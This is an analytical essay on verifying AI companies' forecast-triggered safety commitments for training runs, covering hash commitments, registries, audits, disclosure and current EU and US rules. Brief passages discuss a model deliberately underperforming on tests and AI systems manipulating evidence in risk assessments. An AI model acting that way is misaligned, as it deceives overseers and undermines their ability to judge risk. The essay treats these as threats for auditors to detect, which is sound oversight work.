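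People are also unreliable judges of the evidence that training produces. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A monthly score is often weak evidence. If a model can solve 20% of such tasks, chance alone moves its score on 100 tasks by about four points in either direction. Executives with full discretion might well call off the build after one disappointing checkpoint, and then respond too slowly to a dramatic one.

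The case for discretion is stronger when the action is a pause. A mistaken build wastes $20 million, but a mistaken pause costs five times as much, and an outside evaluator may be slow or may not understand the run well enough to end the pause. A company that distrusts its forecasting method could reasonably let a high forecast start the build automatically but trigger only an urgent outside review of whether to pause, as long as the observed trigger still stops the work without a review.

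## Verification and disclosure

Suppose the company in the example run announces on day 60 that its forecast is 8%, below the 10% cutoff, and carries on as before. The registered method may have given 8%, or it may have given 11% until someone left out an unfavorable test result. The announcement looks the same either way, so an outsider has to be able to check five claims to tell the difference.

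| Claim | Main way to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol existed before the data | A dated fingerprint of the document | The company may have run secret tests earlier |
| It was the only protocol for the run | One numbered registry entry per run | The company may leave a run off the list |
| The inputs were true and complete | Logs, computing records, reruns and staff reports | Missing results are hard to find |
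| The forecast follows from the inputs | An auditor runs the registered code | Nobody can rerun a human panel |
| The company took the promised action | Inspection of the spending and the finished safeguards | "Starting work" can mean very little |

A forecast's dates and arithmetic are easy to check with existing tools, but its inputs are much harder to check and are also what companies most want to keep secret.

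### A dated fingerprint

A company could prove the date of its protocol by publishing the whole document before training starts. Many companies would refuse, because the protocol describes the planned run and the earlier models used to make the forecast. A hash commitment lets a company prove that a document existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone.

1. The company saves the finished protocol as a single file.
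2. It adds a long random string to the end of the file and keeps both secret.
3. It puts the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256 the fingerprint has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes it completely.
4. Before day 0, it publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit later.
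5. When it is time to show the protocol, it releases the file and the random string. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two.

With m for the protocol, r for the random string and ∥ for joining them, the fingerprint is

$$f = \text{SHA-256}(m \,\|\, r).$$

This works because no one knows a practical way to write a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to the file. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the cutoff was a whole percentage, a rival who knew everything else in the protocol could compute the fingerprints of 100 versions and see which one matched. A single forecast, such as "11%", would be just as easy to guess from its fingerprint.

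Someone other than the company has to confirm the date of a forecast. In 1995, the timestamping firm Surety began printing cryptographic fingerprints in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, which makes them very hard to backdate. A registry run by a regulator would be more convenient and could refuse late entries.

The fingerprint proves only that the file existed on that date. The company could have tested an early version of the model in secret the week before, and then written a protocol that it knew would give a low forecast.

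The company could also register several protocols. Suppose it publishes five fingerprints before day 0, calculates all five forecasts on day 60 and reveals only the protocol with the lowest forecast. If it used the five independent methods described earlier, each of which catches 80% of justified alarms, it would catch only 33%. The company could then choose its protocol after seeing the forecasts, which registration was meant to prevent, and still have a genuine dated proof for the one it revealed.

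The registry has to number every training run and accept only one protocol for each. Each protocol should contain its run's number, so that the company can't swap protocols between runs. The commitment has to name the registry, because otherwise the company could file a different protocol with each of several registries. If the company never opens an entry, the trigger should count as having fired.

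### Registered trials that nobody checked

Medicine has had public registries for decades, and its experience suggests that registration does little unless someone compares the entry with the result. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre, Henry Drysdale and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes the researchers had declared beforehand with those they reported in the published article. All five journals endorsed guidelines under which authors should report every declared outcome and explain any change.

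Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal and request a correction. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the declared primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes that were not labeled as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The share of letters published ranged from none to all, depending on the journal.

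Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, so a discrepancy isn't proof of cheating. The problem was that readers couldn't see the change. Without registration, Goldacre and colleagues would have had nothing to compare the articles with. But authors, reviewers and editors had all let the discrepancies through, even though the original entries were often easy to find online.

An AI company's protocol would be harder to check than a trial's, because most of the evidence would be private. Speed also matters more, because a correction to the day-60 forecast that took 99 days would arrive on day 159, nine days after the safeguards should have been finished. The commitment should name the person who makes the comparison, give them a few days to do it, and allow them to publish the result without the company's permission.

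### Recalculating the forecast

If the forecast comes from a fitted curve, the auditor can run the registered code on the registered data and should get the same number. AI forecasters' answers vary slightly between runs, so the auditor can check the saved answers and rerun a few of the forecasts. With a human panel, the auditor can only confirm who answered, when, and how the company combined the answers.

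A company can describe an accurate number misleadingly. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. METR, which calculated 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

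Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate. But because the threshold was two, the gap between 1.97 and two was very important, and readers could not see how small it was. A forecast trigger has the same problem near its cutoff, so the protocol should require forecasts to one decimal place and specify how to round them. In the example run, the trigger fires at 10.0% but not at 9.9%.

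### Checking the test scores

Correct code still produces a false forecast if the scores are false. Suppose the model succeeds in 150 of 300 attempts across three runs of the sealed test, an average of 50 per run, and the company wants to report an average of 45. To do that, someone would have to relabel 15 successes as failures. An auditor who regrades 60 of the 300 saved transcripts, chosen at random, has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 15.

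Repeating the whole test would be a weaker check because two accurately reported averages of three runs typically differ by about four points. A new average of 50 would therefore not prove that the reported 45 was false. If the attempts are independent, a conventional statistical test would detect the false report only about a third of the time.

Repeating the test is better than checking transcripts at catching a company that tested the wrong model. If the company used a checkpoint from a month earlier, the transcripts would be genuine, but the score might be 31 instead of 50. A repeat on the correct checkpoint would reveal the difference. The auditor has to know which checkpoint is correct, so the company should register a fingerprint of each set of weights on the day it saves them.

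Neither check catches a model that deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and one example in the lowest tier is a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed". A company could give such an instruction, or train the model to underperform on tasks that look like the sealed ones. The auditor should therefore write the prompts, and should be able to fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

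The records may also become less trustworthy as AI does more of the work. Anthropic says in its policy that AI systems might be responsible for much of the research behind risk assessments by the time they greatly accelerate AI research. It therefore wants the analysis to allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. At a minimum, the model under test shouldn't be able to write to the logs that the auditor reads.

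### Finding what the company left out

Regrading transcripts can't reveal a test or a training run that the company never listed. Computing records help, because large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose the example run uses 60% of the company's chips, and the logs don't account for 3% of all chip time. A hidden run over the same 180 days could then be at most one-twentieth the size of the example run.

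A run that small probably wouldn't cross the threshold, but it could still distort the forecast. The company based its curve on six smaller models. The largest used a quarter of the example run's computing power, and the third largest used a thirty-sixth. A hidden model that used a twentieth would fall between those two, and the company could leave it out of the fit if its score was worryingly high.

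The auditor can compare the company's logs with outside evidence, such as electricity bills and invoices for rented chips. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests also checking whether the company's stated figures for the expected length of a run, its computing power, the size of its dataset and the capability it expects are consistent with one another. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. This test is crude because new training methods change the relationship between the figures, but it would catch a forecast based on a much smaller run than the company was planning.

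The outside evaluator, not the company, should hold the sealed tasks. The tasks still become less secret each time the company tests a checkpoint, because they pass through its computers. The evaluator can reduce this exposure by running the tasks on separate machines and keeping the transcripts. It can also write spare tasks of the same difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets to see whether the original tasks have leaked.

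Staff sometimes know things that aren't recorded in any log. Anthropic has a process for reporting possible breaches of its policy anonymously. More than one person can receive the reports, those who make them are protected against retaliation, and the board gets quarterly updates. In March 2026 it published an expanded version of the process that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

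Channels for reporting false forecasts work better when more people know what the company promised. If each employee who could recognise a false forecast had a 10% chance of reporting it, three such employees would give a 27% chance of at least one report, and twenty would give 88%. These figures are simplified, because employees influence one another, but they are a good reason to show the protocol to more people than the few who run it.

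### Verifying the training run

In 2025 and 2026, verification of frontier training mostly meant giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that embedded evaluators would check training pipelines as well as finished models.

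In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

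METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research. It objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a survey of how staff used the models. In November it said that Anthropic's models might have crossed the research threshold in July. This candour doesn't settle the question of authority, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a review it disliked. A forecast commitment could fix this by guaranteeing the auditor access until a stated date after the run, with the fee paid in advance.

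Technical methods would reduce the need to trust anyone, but they are much less mature. Researchers have demonstrated some of them on a small scale.

- Replaying part of the run. The auditor takes two saved checkpoints, repeats the training between them and sees whether the first really leads to the second. Chips of different types round numbers slightly differently, so honest replays can drift apart. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed this problem for models of up to 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.
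- Mathematical proof of training. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system in 2024 that proves a model came from a committed dataset without revealing either. It needed about 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate 100,000 steps would take almost three years.
- Chips that vouch for their software. Nvidia has sold chips with this feature, called attestation, since before 2025. That year Christoph Schnabl and colleagues used similar hardware to run safety tests on a public model, so that neither the tester nor the model's owner had to reveal anything to the other. Other researchers showed in the same year that a person with physical access and under $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the processors such systems rely on. That is a serious weakness here, since the company under audit owns the building.

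Other methods were still proposals. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that AI chips should regularly record fingerprints of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could pick chips at random and ask the company to account for the fingerprints they found. This would be the best protection against hidden training runs, but it would require new chip software and an inspection body.

For a commitment signed today, the sensible choice is a resident auditor with access to logs, bills and checkpoints, along with replays of short stretches of training. Repeating one day of a 180-day run takes about 0.6% of the run's total computation. An audit like this would probably catch a careless or mildly dishonest company, but not one prepared to forge its records systematically.

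The promised action is easier to inspect than the training run. If the safeguards take 90 days and $20 million to build, the protocol can set milestones, such as ordering hardware by day 30 and installing monitoring by day 60. Without milestones, a company could meet the commitment just by holding a meeting. Once the safeguards are finished, the evaluator can attack them to test whether they work.

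### Who should see what, and when

An auditor can see far more than the public can, and the commitment has to specify how much of that difference is justified. A possible schedule for the example run follows.

| Audience | Before training | At each forecast | When the trigger fires | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Protocol, training plan and earlier results | Scores, logs, code and the forecast | Budget and milestones for the safeguards | All computing records |
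| Regulator | Protocol, dates and planned computing power | The probability and the auditor's check, within two days | The action plan | The auditor's full report |
| Staff | The protocol, except security details | The probability | The decision and the reasons for it | The auditor's report, lightly redacted |
| Public | The event, horizon, cutoff, promised action and fingerprint | Confirmation that the company forecast on time | The fact that it fired, within 14 days | The protocol, every forecast and the outcomes, within six months |

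The public gets the cutoff before training because a secret cutoff can't reassure anyone. The public gets the forecasts later, when they are less useful to rivals. The horizon of the forecast made on day 180 ends on day 314, so outsiders can score every forecast from the run within six months of the end of training.

Belfield gives good reasons for companies to tell governments about expensive training runs before they begin. Governments can then prepare their cyber defences, and the people who test models can plan their work. The burden is small because a company planning such a run already has the information. Belfield also recommends splitting some disclosures between the public and governments. For example, a company could say publicly whether its security meets its own commitments, but give the details of its defences only to governments.

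#### Trade secrets

The probability reveals little, but the data behind it could be very useful to competitors. A curve of test scores against computing power shows how efficiently a company turns money into capability. There is also a safety reason to keep the data private, since publishing a better training method could speed up all AI developers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

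A lighter review a few weeks earlier had the opposite problem, which was limited access rather than redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. Deeper access will usually mean more redactions, but it is still preferable, provided the auditor can say what kind of evidence is missing and whether it changed the conclusion.

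A company can leave evidence out of a public report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to assess, but relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. An auditor of forecasts should have to assess such omissions as well as any redactions.

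#### Security

If the company announces on day 60 that the trigger has fired, thieves learn that it thinks its model might become dangerous and that stronger safeguards are up to 90 days away. Delaying the announcement until day 150 would avoid this, but it would also remove the public pressure to finish the work on time, and many people inside the company would know anyway.

The compromise in the schedule is to announce the fact and the area of risk but not the state of the defences. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra's cyber abilities a day after reaching it, so at least one company has judged prompt public notice tolerable, even for a model that already existed. Storing raw scores and training plans from every company would also make the regulator an attractive target for attackers, so it should routinely receive the probability and the auditor's check, and ask for raw data only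 when it needs them.

#### Signals to rivals

Competitors might react to an alarm by speeding up. The cutoff determines how much they learn from it. With the calibrated forecasts described earlier, 40 of 100 runs that start at 4% set off a 10% trigger, and four of those 40 cross the threshold. The announcement therefore raises a rival's estimate from 4% to 10%, which is too small an increase to justify reorganising a company. Announcing a forecast of 60% would reveal much more, so the schedule delays publishing the numerical forecasts.

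The promised action also affects what rivals learn from an alarm. They learn that they have a chance to catch up if the developer must stop training, but not if it must only start work on safeguards.

A company may also want to say that its next model could be dangerously capable, because some investors would be impressed. Anthropic's statements about its research threshold appeared in a stock-market prospectus, where misleading investors is illegal. This gives a company some reason to avoid both overstating and understating what its models can do. Publishing every forecast later also helps, because outsiders could see whether a company habitually raised false alarms.

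Regulators could publish combined figures sooner. The European Commission says its AI Office chairs the taskforce of companies that have signed the EU code. The office could collect their forecasts and publish only the average, although if very few companies took part, a rival might still work out whose forecast had moved the average.

### Reporting duties today

Current rules require companies to disclose a good deal about risk, but mostly when they release a model, which is too late for a forecast trigger.

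#### The European Union

The EU comes closest to early notice. The AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass a set amount of training computing power. Under the code, the company must have an approved safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approving it. If the company in the example run knew on day 0 that the model would pass the limit, the AI Office would have the framework, including the timeline estimate, by about day 49, before the day-60 forecast. But a company with an approved framework doesn't have to write a new one for each run or file individual forecasts.

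The code's next major disclosure is the model report, due when the model goes on the market. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. It must also describe, at a high level, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability. That period is longer than the example run's 134-day horizon, so a company could include its forecast here. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more, which is useful for an auditor.

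The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

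Samwald and colleagues also wrote two protections into the code's opening recitals. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under the AI Act, and it must treat information about future plans as subject to change. The second protection should cover probabilities but not the protocol, because a method the company can change at will is no longer registered.

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules underlying the code from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market.

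#### Anthropic's reviews

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It commits to a full outside review if a report covers "highly capable" models and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted copy within a week of the board receiving the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must assess whether the redactions were reasonable. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection.

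These are good terms, and a forecast commitment could copy most of them. But 30 days is too long for a monthly forecast. The review is also compulsory only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. Its November announcement concerned future models, so it may not have made the review compulsory for current ones. The trust can request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

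Anthropic has an outside party check roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. This review is well suited to checking dates and registry entries, but a 180-day run could start and finish between two reviews.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the tasks named in its policy with others, and left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible. In a forecast protocol, however, replacing the tasks would make the new scores incomparable with earlier ones, and poor prompting would make the forecast too low. Anthropic also responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If a company with a forecast trigger did that in the middle of a run, its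 134-day horizon would be too short to cover the new interval.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months by default, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel.

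SB 53 does not require a forecast, but a company that put a forecast trigger in its published framework would break the law by ignoring it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the safeguards in the example run cost $20 million, so the fine alone would not give a cynical company enough reason to build them. The company could also amend its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework said that amendments apply only to later runs, it would be harder for the company to avoid the safeguards this way after an alarm.

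Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

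GovAI describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and for the EU's AI Act. A company that adopted a forecast trigger now might therefore influence later rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on the EU code and SB 53, has an obvious place for such a trigger in its section on the estimated time until the company's models reach higher tiers of risk.

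### A specimen commitment

The protocol would contain the definitions, the list of safeguards and the forecasting method. A complete commitment for the example run could read as follows:

> Before day 0, the company will lodge one protocol with the registrar under this run's number. It will forecast on day 0 and every 30 days while it holds the weights. Each forecast gives the probability that, within 134 days, any model it holds will solve an average of at least 50 of the 100 sealed tasks over three runs. If a forecast is 10.0% or higher, the company will start building the listed safeguards within 14 days and finish within another 90 days, whatever later forecasts show. A late or missing forecast counts as 10.0%. Only the evaluator can approve acting on a lower figure. If a model reaches an average of 50 before the safeguards work, the company will stop training and using it. The evaluator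 will hold the tasks, inspect logs and computing records, and recalculate every forecast. It may publish its conclusions, and describe what the company redacted, without the company's consent. The company will send each forecast to the regulator within two days and announce within 14 days that a forecast has reached 10.0%. It will publish the protocol and all forecasts within six months of the run's end. Amendments apply only to later runs.
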